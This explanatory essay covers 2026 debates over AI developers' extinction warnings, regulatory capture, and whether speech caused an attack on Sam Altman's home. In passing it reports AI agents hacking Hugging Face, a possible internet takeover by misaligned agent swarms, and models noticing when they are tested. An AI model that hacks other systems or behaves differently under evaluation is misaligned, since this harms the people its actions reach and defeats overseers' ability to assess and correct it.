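The early reposts show that people who wanted the warning to spread noticed it quickly. They could have done so without coordinating, because advocates follow AI researchers and one another. Even a planned launch would not explain how widely the post was viewed, since campaigners promote many posts and almost none reach 100 million views. Townhall also repeated a claim that Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic, though he told Axios he had spent four months there.

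Chance probably explains a good part of the difference between Coxon and people who left earlier. In the example of the ten engineers, one person being slightly more cautious made the difference between all ten speaking out and none doing so. Online, a few early reposts or a quick reply from Hubinger could have a similar effect. The summer's incidents probably made widespread alarm much more likely, and they gave Coxon's interviewers something concrete to ask about. There are too few cases to tell how many of the views he received were due to those incidents.

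### Speaking up or changing their minds

thezvi describes the episode as a preference cascade, and for people inside the industry there is decent evidence for this. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. thezvi adds that interviews about extinction tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from talking. After Coxon resigned, Robert O'Callahan left a Google team working on faster AI chips because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

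But much of this opinion was already public. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction a global priority, and the July letter had more than 1,100 signatures. Employees seem to have been blunter in September. Saying that AI "could kill all humans" is socially riskier than signing a letter about pacing, and it also makes a better headline. Anonymous estimates from the same employees before and after September would show whether their beliefs had changed as well.

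Public attention rose much more clearly than belief did. Shor found a sharp increase in AI's importance to voters, but the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between 2023 and the summer. Polls on extinction used different questions before and after the resignation, so we can't tell from them whether more people came to expect it. thezvi doubted that the full shift in attitudes would remain after adjusting for salience. Agenda-setting explains a rise in attention without either kind of cascade. An availability cascade could still have followed, because people who hear about extinction every week may gradually come to think it more likely.

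### Criticism of the September coverage

Forlini mainly objected that Coxon offered no proof. He published no emails or screenshots, named no project that regulators could stop and proposed no law. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, since he revealed nothing secret about either company. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy".

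They are right that the posts are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs is much better supported, because colleagues confirmed it under their own names. Forlini also expected the post to create more anxiety than change. Two days later Amodei called for slower development, although he may well have been working on a long essay before Coxon resigned. Forlini did think the vagueness might help by encouraging other researchers to speak without feeling that they had to prove everything first.

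Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, criticised the television coverage more directly. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long disputed the industry's claims, defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his testimony about what people at the two companies think. But he complained that journalists rarely separate what Coxon is in a position to know from what he is speculating about. Coxon's three years of pretraining research qualify him to describe how models behave and what colleagues say, but give him no special knowledge of whether a hostile AI could kill eight billion people. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer whose reply Willison (2026) summarised, objected that explanations of how AI would do this rely on "hand-wavy extrapolation".

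In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the word "AI" misleading. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, weak safeguards and permission to run for days without supervision. Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents, and he cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of these agents' records that found no severe incidents. He argues that developers could stop building the dangerous kind with almost no loss of revenue.

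This distinction would have helped a frightened viewer, but it only partly answers Hubinger, who was worried about future systems far more capable than today's agents. The two men disagree about whether agents of this kind can become superintelligent on their own, which Newport doubts. Newport's headline also did some of what he objected to, since Hubinger had admitted to a risk and nobody at Anthropic had threatened anyone.

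Science and Culture suspected the press of self-interest, because drama about AI makes technology journalists seem more important. That is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't show that they got anything wrong. Axios told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but defended its decision to report them. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly worried. Because these people see models before the public does, Axios thought that it would be reckless to ignore them and that members of Congress in particular needed to know about their concerns.

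That defence is only partly right. Researchers disagree about extinction, and Hubinger's figure lies between the median and the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so reporting it did not promote a fringe view. But covering a disagreement also requires presenting the other side, which an interview with Coxon alone could not do. Hubinger's post gave a number without the reasoning behind it, so viewers could not judge whether it was better founded than Marcus's confidence that humanity will survive 2030.

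## Warnings about AI from the people who build it

Some of the most alarming statements about AI have come from people who were building it or were about to. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman gave reasons to fear superhuman AI, which he called "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but unlikely to kill everyone.

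Before OpenAI existed, when Altman ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, he told an interviewer that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, pointed out that the business leaders leading AI development were among those warning about it.

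In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that "humanity needs to wake up", though he thought the odds of overcoming the risks were good. At that point he asked only for limited rules and called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He would support much stronger measures if there were better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

By June, Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests by outside experts and a government agency that could block dangerous models. He cited Anthropic's experience with Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, he called for the slowdown he had ruled out in January. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes his plan. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies,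 companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democracies would then negotiate with authoritarian governments. At the end of November, he proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

Amodei had said in advance what kind of evidence would change his mind, and the events of the summer fit that description fairly well. But by then Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so people who distrust him have another explanation for his change of mind.

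### Newton's reply to Altman

After the attack on his home, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade describing AI as a threat to human existence. In his view, the public's dislike of AI was "co-created by the people building the systems" rather than invented by journalists, because those people kept telling everyone that AI was imminent and dangerous. Newton thinks they were being honest, and he saw no reason for people to calm down just as the predictions were starting to look right. He added that none of this meant Altman deserved to be attacked.

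This is a good answer to Altman's call for calm, but Newton's evidence is a list of quotations, which can't show how much they frightened anyone. Musk and Altman had warned about AI for years, but public concern jumped only after people could use ChatGPT. The 2023 statement came during that jump and may have added to it, and Amodei's forecasts about jobs probably reached more people than Altman's old blog post. Most of the public also heard these warnings through journalists, who decided which ones to put in headlines.

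Newton's reply doesn't address Altman's complaint about the *New Yorker* profile. That article was mainly about whether Altman tells the truth, and it could have made people angry at him even if no chief executive had ever mentioned extinction.

### The argument that doom is a sales pitch

Many critics think AI developers issue warnings out of self-interest. They argue that warnings make AI look powerful, which attracts investors, and that rules written in response would favour the companies that already lead.

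Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the best case that people take AI's danger as a sign of its power. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so its makers have to convince people that it will change everything. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". Jacob Coxon insisted when he resigned that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, but thinks such warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

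A column in Mint adds that executives who admit their products' faults look exceptionally responsible, which makes them seem the best people to protect everyone from AI. Its claim that they try to protect the coming share sales by not blaming any particular company is less convincing, since Amodei's September essay described at length what OpenAI's agents had done.

The argument about rules is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that this usually happens, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes in discussing Amodei's plan. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running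 a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains how regulatory capture would work. Heavy regulation would stop Anthropic's competitors before they became a threat, because new companies don't have Anthropic's money to spend on audits and reports.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) includes a different charge, that talking about extinction lets companies appear to welcome regulation while they avoid rules on the less dramatic technology they already sell and awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. A company trying to distract lawmakers wants them to do little about its current products, while one seeking regulatory capture needs them to pass demanding new laws. A company could want both, but evidence for one strategy is not evidence for the other.

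### Whether danger attracts money

Musk and Altman gave their early warnings about superhuman AI before ChatGPT or Claude existed, so the fear was not invented to sell chatbots. The field studying the danger was tiny at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that two of the field's main research institutes had budgets of about $1 million a year each, and that Musk had donated $10 million for research on the potential risks of advanced AI. But this history doesn't show why executives repeat the warning now, because a belief held for ten years may since have become profitable.

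Some AI stocks fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown. An index of chip companies dropped 6% in early trading, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that Meta and Alphabet rose, as did software companies whose business AI might disrupt. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors were starting to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

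Investors therefore seem to have treated the essay mainly as news about spending. If they had taken it as proof of how powerful AI is, shares in the companies that sell AI chips should have risen.

The market's reaction is still an imperfect test of the sales-pitch argument, because Amodei described a danger and also proposed a slowdown. Altman also said that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which alone could have hurt SoftBank. Oil prices and an expected rise in interest rates were also pushing shares down, and the Nasdaq Composite closed down only 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

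Altman cited safety as a reason to postpone his own share sale, which counts against the view that the September warnings were meant to attract buyers to such sales. Anthropic went ahead with its sale. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, it warned of "existential risks to humanity" and devoted 80 of 261 pages to risks of all kinds. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and the price rose 17% on the first day, DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reported.

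The sale shows that a warning of extinction doesn't always scare investors away, but it is weak evidence that the warning attracted them. Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, as DMNews points out. Anthropic's revenue had also grown 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quoted an analyst, Trevor Noren, who thought that misbehaving models cast doubt on the company's ability to keep growing.

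Amodei wrote in January that many people had told him to stop advocating regulation, but that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year he had been doing so. He meant that speaking out had not hurt the company. A critic could use the same figure to argue that it had helped, though revenue growth probably explains much of the rise.

There is less evidence about customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. So in their advertising, AI companies mostly promise help with everyday tasks and don't mention catastrophe. Sacks thinks that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. If he is right, stories about agents that hack other companies should reduce their developers' sales, which would contradict the idea that making AI seem dangerous helps sell it.

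A reputation for caution may help an AI company more than a reputation for danger. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits had chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, that other companies then took more interest in those practices, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates give that reason because they want to fit in at Anthropic. A reputation for caution is most valuable when people believe the product could be dangerous, so Anthropic could benefit indirectly from fear of AI.

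Some of Anthropic's competitors and suppliers don't think fear is good for business. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told her staff in April that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and control by an elite, and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win, Platformer reported. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the developers' fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, so if warnings of doom increased demand for AI, Huang would have reason to encourage them. These reactions are evidence that such warnings don't help sell AI in general. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic, which may stand out as the careful company partly because its rivals sound less worried.

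### Whether regulation would favour the leaders

The rules that Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt, however large its model. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

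This largely answers the claim that his rules would crush new companies. But Anthropic also wants lawmakers to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on what a model can do. The rules could then reach smaller companies as powerful models become cheaper to train.

Limits on the pace of progress are a better argument for regulatory capture than the cost of paperwork. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on a test and its rival's scores 80. If the law lets each gain at most 10 points a year and both do, the rival will still be 20 points behind after five years. If the law holds back only the leader, the rival can catch up. Whether a limit protects Anthropic therefore depends on how lawmakers write it, including which companies it covers. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* points out that slower development could save the company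 billions in training costs but could also let rivals narrow its lead.

OpenAI's lobbying is evidence that leading AI companies do not all want regulation. According to Newton, OpenAI opposed a California bill on safety standards, lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and supported an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Anthropic, by contrast, backed laws in several states that require developers to be more transparent. OpenAI spent years lobbying against strict rules, which suggests it did not expect them to mainly help leading companies like itself.

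The American Conservative also objects to Amodei's suggestion that the evaluation group METR check the companies. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to the magazine, it gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. This conflict of interest is a concern even for people who agree with Amodei about the danger. Under the plan Amodei published in November, government agencies would test models themselves or license others to do it, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). That would help only if the agencies looked closely at such ties before granting a licence.

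### Whether a warning is sincere, useful or true

Warnings about AI from the people who build it raise three separate questions: whether the warnings benefit their companies, whether they believe the warnings, and whether the warnings are true. Similarly, a locksmith who says that burglaries are rising will sell more locks if people believe him, but he may also believe it himself, and burglary figures would show whether he is right. People who call the AI warnings marketing often treat an answer to one question as an answer to all three. Serazio avoids this by arguing only that the warnings are useful to the companies.

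The best evidence of sincerity comes from people who gave something up to speak. Coxon, for example, left Anthropic before his shares there vested. thezvi argues that if the companies wanted to spread fear, they would not discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking. This is evidence against the claim that the warnings are a crude publicity campaign. But large companies control what employees say about most things, and a company that profited from carefully worded warnings would also want to stop its staff from giving warnings in their own words. An employee's resignation is also better evidence of the employee's sincerity than of the chief executive's.

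Sacks doubts Amodei's sincerity. He told CBS News that it made no sense to run an AI company while believing that AI would end humanity. Amodei wrote in January that if one company refuses to build AI, others will build it nearly as fast, and he believes the risk depends heavily on how companies build it. His argument is coherent but convenient, because it would justify continuing to build AI at almost any level of danger.

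In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for the government, pointing out that they set the pace themselves, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their warnings were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because a company that truly fears AI might still refuse to slow down alone if a less careful rival could take its place. Sacks replied that the two leading companies could agree not to build superintelligence. But in the same post he told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law. That law bars competitors from agreeing to limit competition, so it might make such an agreement risky.

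Anthropic's record on this test is mixed. Infobae observed in September that the only step the company had promised to take on its own was to let outsiders inspect its work. By the end of November, it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times. This figure probably understates the company's effort, since some safety work needs little computing power, but the share still looks small given a warning of extinction.

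None of this shows whether the warnings are true. Amodei could be sincere but wrong, or exaggerating a real danger. People seem to have become more willing to believe the warnings after they saw AI systems misbehave. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many on the American left had stopped thinking of AI risk as a marketing tactic, and she gave Bernie Sanders much of the credit. She also said that the Hugging Face attack and other safety incidents had coincided with public anger about data centres. The attack was better evidence than another essay would have been, because the executives' motives had no bearing on whether it happened.

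Some warnings are easier to check because they give a time frame. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, if it were as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It will be clear by September 2027 whether this has happened. If it hasn't, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that it could happen if the agents were that badly aligned.

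### The choice between silence and alarm

Even developers who are sincere and right about the danger have no comfortable option. Describing it frightens people who can do little about it, but keeping quiet leaves those people unable to protect themselves or vote for someone who would protect them.

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns. In the same post, which provoked Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering, he argued that people could cope with AI only by "mastering our own fears". He also called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media. That description probably frightened more readers than it informed, and he could have argued for openness without it.

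Amodei faced the same difficulty in January. He hoped his essay would "jolt people awake", but in it he also asked people to discuss the risks in a sober and factual way.

Sacks told CBS News that AI companies should not make the public afraid that they can't control their technology. This is sound advice if they can control it, but otherwise following it would leave the public with a false sense of safety. In its prospectus, Anthropic admitted that its models may notice when they are being tested, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Customers who rely on those tests need to know this, even if it is unsettling. The disclosure is also more useful than a general warning about extinction, because researchers can work on this weakness and regulators can ask about it.

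Anthropic had to disclose these dangers to prospective shareholders in its prospectus because they would be risking their money. The law gave the company no similar duty to warn the rest of the public, who would face the same dangers. In September the prospectus was still confidential, and the public learned its contents from journalists who had seen a copy.

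## Whether words can be blamed for violence

United States law almost never punishes people for violence that someone else commits after hearing or reading their words. Neither *The New Yorker*'s profile of Altman nor Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction comes close to being illegal. Anyone who blames such writing for an attack therefore has to use a looser standard of responsibility, which requires less proof and covers far more speech.

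### Five ideas of responsibility

Incitement is speech intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. The test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" against the government. Advocating violence in general was not enough for a conviction. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court applied the test to a protester who had shouted, as police cleared a street, that the crowd would take it later. It overturned his conviction because he had at most called for a crime at some indefinite time. The profile of Altman urged nobody to commit a crime, and people read an 18,000-word article alone, with plenty of time to think.

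A true threat is a serious statement that the speaker intends to commit unlawful violence against a person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry it out, because the law also protects people from the fear that threats cause. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors have had to show that the speaker at least consciously ignored a substantial risk that people would take the words as a threat. Critical journalism about an executive is not a true threat, even if it upsets the executive, because it contains no statement of intent to commit violence.

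Susan Benesch, a human rights lawyer, uses the term dangerous speech for any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. She considers the message, the speaker, the audience, the medium and the historical context. The speaker does not have to intend harm, and Benesch generally prefers answering such speech to banning it. Dangerous messages typically compare people to vermin or portray them as a mortal danger. People who warn of extinction come close to portraying AI developers as a mortal danger, since they tell readers that the developers' work could kill them. But they usually accuse developers of recklessness rather than of wanting anyone dead, and some developers say the same about themselves.

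An anonymous blogger popularised the term stochastic terrorism in 2011. It means vilifying a target to a mass audience until an attack becomes likely, although nobody can predict who will carry it out. People who use the term usually imply that the speaker is counting on an attack. The claim is about how often attacks happen, so a single attack can't prove it. An accuser would have to show that the target suffered more attacks than it otherwise would have. Without that evidence, people can attach the label to almost any harsh critic after an attack.

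The weakest connection between words and violence is that an attacker had read or heard someone's words and drew on them. Mark David Chapman was carrying *The Catcher in the Rye* when he killed John Lennon in 1980, and he offered the novel as his explanation. This is evidence about Chapman, but it has no bearing on whether J. D. Salinger did anything wrong.

| Idea | Content | Speaker | Audience | Likelihood of violence |
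|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Advocates breaking the law | Means to bring it about | People able to act at once | Probable and imminent |
| True threat | Announces violence by the speaker | At least reckless about how people will take it | People who could take it seriously | Need not be probable |
| Dangerous speech | Makes violence against a group seem acceptable or necessary | Influence matters, intent does not | Fears or resents the group | Higher than without the speech |
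| Stochastic terrorism | Vilifies a target again and again | Usually knows or intends the effect | Very large, with a few people ready to act | More attacks, by unpredictable people |
| Part of an attacker's beliefs | Anything the attacker drew on | Nothing to show | The attacker alone | Nothing to show |

### Blame without a crime

A writer can deserve blame without having broken any law, but the words lead to violence only if an attacker decides to act. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people don't ordinarily trace the cause of harm back past someone's free and deliberate act, so if a reader burns down a house, they say the reader caused the fire.

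To fairly blame a writer for a reader's violence, an accuser should show that the writer could foresee violence, could have made the same point with less risk, and had no good enough reason for taking the risk. There are exceptions, such as when the writer urged the reader to commit violence or told him where to find the victim. Foreseeing a tiny chance of violence can't be enough, because then nobody could report on the misconduct of a powerful person whom many people already hate.

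Whether a report is true affects whether it can be blamed for violence, but doesn't settle the question. An invented accusation has no public value that could justify even a small risk to the person accused, whereas an accurate report on whether OpenAI's chief executive keeps his promises is useful to everyone who depends on them.

A California court considered a similar problem after a group of young people assaulted a nine-year-old girl on a San Francisco beach in 1974, allegedly copying a scene from a film NBC had broadcast a few days earlier. Her lawyers argued that the network had been negligent. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), the appeals court ruled that she could not win damages without proving incitement, because the fear of such lawsuits would make broadcasters censor themselves. The alleged imitation of a specific scene is a much closer connection than anyone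 has shown between the profile and the attack on Altman's home.

### What research on speech and violence has found

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda provides striking evidence that broadcasts can increase killing. The radio station RTLM called members of the Tutsi minority cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and read out the names of people to hunt down. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. The hills were unrelated to how much people hated their neighbours, so a difference in killing between the two groups probably came from the radio. The study measured participation in the killing by the number of people prosecuted in each village.

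He estimated that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence. It caused more militia violence indirectly, in neighbouring villages, than directly, in villages with reception. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, is more sceptical of the radio's importance because most of them said they were recruited face to face. The two findings are partly compatible, since people who heard the broadcasts could have recruited others.

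AI coverage barely resembles RTLM's broadcasts, which told listeners to kill while the authorities and organised militias were carrying out a genocide. The study shows that mass media can cause violence on a huge scale under those conditions, but it also suggests that most of the killing would have happened without the station.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) studied a setting closer to ordinary politics. It covered 3,335 attacks on refugees in 4,466 German municipalities over about two years, and measured hostility to refugees using posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD. When that hostility rose, attacks increased more in places with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar places. Angry people might both write posts and attack refugees, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at Facebook and internet outages, and found that the relationship largely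 disappeared during them. An outage blocks the posts without changing the events that angered people, so this is good evidence that social media itself contributed.

Like the hostile comments about Altman, most of the posts did not tell anyone to attack. But refugees lived all over Germany, so a hostile reader had potential victims nearby, and he often had friends who shared his views. Only a handful of AI executives are famous, and they have guards. Müller and Schwarz also found that the right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports on the same subject. Their study therefore gives more reason to worry about comment threads than about critical journalism.

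In *Fueling the Fire*, Kalmoe (2014) tested the effect of individual words in three experiments before the 2010 US congressional elections. Two of the experiments used nationally representative samples. Participants saw the same political advertisements either in plain language or with mild violent metaphors, such as promises to "fight" for something. He then asked whether they agreed, for example, that some problems with government "could be fixed with a few well-aimed bullets". The metaphors increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, particularly young adults, but had much less effect on the average participant.

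Of the three studies, Kalmoe's is the closest in form to a survey experiment on AI news. Journalists write about an AI "race" or "arms race", the kind of phrase his result concerns. But "AI could kill everyone" is a literal claim, and his experiments don't show how people respond to literal claims. They also measured agreement with a sentence, which is very different from making a petrol bomb.

His result does show how an average can hide a dangerous effect on a few people. As a made-up example, suppose an article raises support for violence by 10 points among the most aggressive 5% of readers and has no effect on anyone else. Average support would rise by half a point, which an ordinary survey experiment would probably miss.

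### The attack and the prosecution

According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama threw the Molotov cocktail at 3:37 a.m. on 10 April and reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m. He hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him and found more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

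The first part was titled "Your Last Warning" and carried his name. In it, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that anyone who advocates killing must "lead by example". He listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be chief executives and board members of AI companies, along with investors. The second part concerned "our impending extinction" and the risk AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas the same day.

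This document comes closer than anything else written in connection with the case to speech that American law can punish. It advocates killing and gives the victims' locations. But to treat it as incitement, prosecutors would have to show that its readers were likely to act at once. They have not needed to, because they charged him over the attacks themselves.

Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that the state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) described the firearm charge as involving a gun, but the federal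 definition of a firearm that Villalobos cites includes incendiary devices. Maxwell reported that, two days after the attack, a hotel housekeeper found a gun in a room under Moreno-Gama's name.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that she had earlier called the case "a property crime at best". His parents said he had never harmed anyone, had recently begun to have mental health problems, and that they were trying to get him treatment.

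Jenkins, the district attorney, said there was no evidence of mental illness. She described him in Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* as someone who "understood what he believed his mission to be" and diligently tried to carry it out. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, so the case depends heavily on whether a jury takes the document as a sincere statement of his aims or as a symptom of mental illness.

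A hearing on 8 July gave some support to the defence's account. The court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not asking for diversion for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial, ABC7 San Francisco reported.

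If Ward is right, it becomes harder to blame writers, because a writer is much less able to foresee what a psychotic reader will do with a text. Somebody in acute psychosis might find a personal instruction in a weather forecast. Hart and Honoré's argument, the usual defence of writers, may not apply here, because it depends on the attacker having chosen freely, and a man in that state may not have.

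Illness and ideas may both have played a part. Psychosis could explain why a young man turned to violence that spring, and what he had read and watched could explain why he targeted an AI executive.

### What Moreno-Gama believed before April

The best evidence of his earlier views is his interview with the podcast *The Last Invention* in late January, when he was 19. Its reporters had found him on the Discord chat server of the protest group Stop AI, where he called himself Butlerian Jihad, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. When a reporter asked him in a private message to explain his interest in violence, he answered that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Longview Investigations, the podcast's producer. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive.

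In The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), the attacker says he became curious about AI when ChatGPT came out while he was at high school. He then watched YouTube videos by people who warn about extinction, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. He hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, but decided that hardly anyone had properly answered his main arguments. By his own account, he talked about AI so much that he became annoying, and his mother suggested he join an organisation. He joined PauseAI in 2024.

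He also told the interviewer, Andy Mills, that people should exhaust peaceful methods before they even think about violence, and he called for a cap or moratorium on new data centres. When Mills asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused and said "no comment". Mills then asked whether somebody should kill Altman. He said no, because one death would make little difference and the idea was not practical. He said his remark about Mangione was a provocation.

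None of this was clearly a crime. He named no victim in the private message, and he could plausibly say he hadn't meant it seriously. In hindsight his answers are still worrying, because he told Mills that killing Altman wouldn't work, not that it would be wrong. Mills found him earnest and cogent, which is some evidence that he held these beliefs before he became ill, though a podcast host can't diagnose anyone from a remote interview.

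Moreno-Gama's posts elsewhere were milder. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) counted 34 messages from him on the group's public Discord server over about two years. Associated Press reported that none contained an explicit call to violence, although the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quoted a message from 3 December 2025 that many peaceful campaigners could have written: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He was still posting on the server in the weeks before the attack, according to KRDO.

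On Stop AI's forum, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped posting after he was firmly told yes. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that he had joined PauseAI, but anyone can enter a public Discord server, so he and PauseAI may have meant different things by joining.

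Substack posts in the name of the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman argued that humanity could not coexist with advanced AI, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*.

### Testing Altman's suggestion against the dates

Semafor summarised the profile on Monday 6 April, the day that Moreno-Gama checked into his San Francisco hotel.

| Date | Event |
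|---|---|
| 2024 | Moreno-Gama joins PauseAI's Discord server |
| December 2025 | He writes that it is time "to actually act" |
| Late January 2026 | He discusses extinction and the killing of Altman with Mills |
| 6 April | *The New Yorker*'s profile is out, and he checks into a San Francisco hotel |
| 8 April | He spends the night in Redding, in northern California |
| 9 April | He returns to the San Francisco hotel |
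| 10 April | The attack |

He was much more likely acting on an earlier plan than reacting to the profile, because Mills had asked him about killing Altman, by name, about ten weeks before. He could still have read the profile in Texas that morning and flown out the same day, since the police records that Maxwell summarised give no hour for the check-in.

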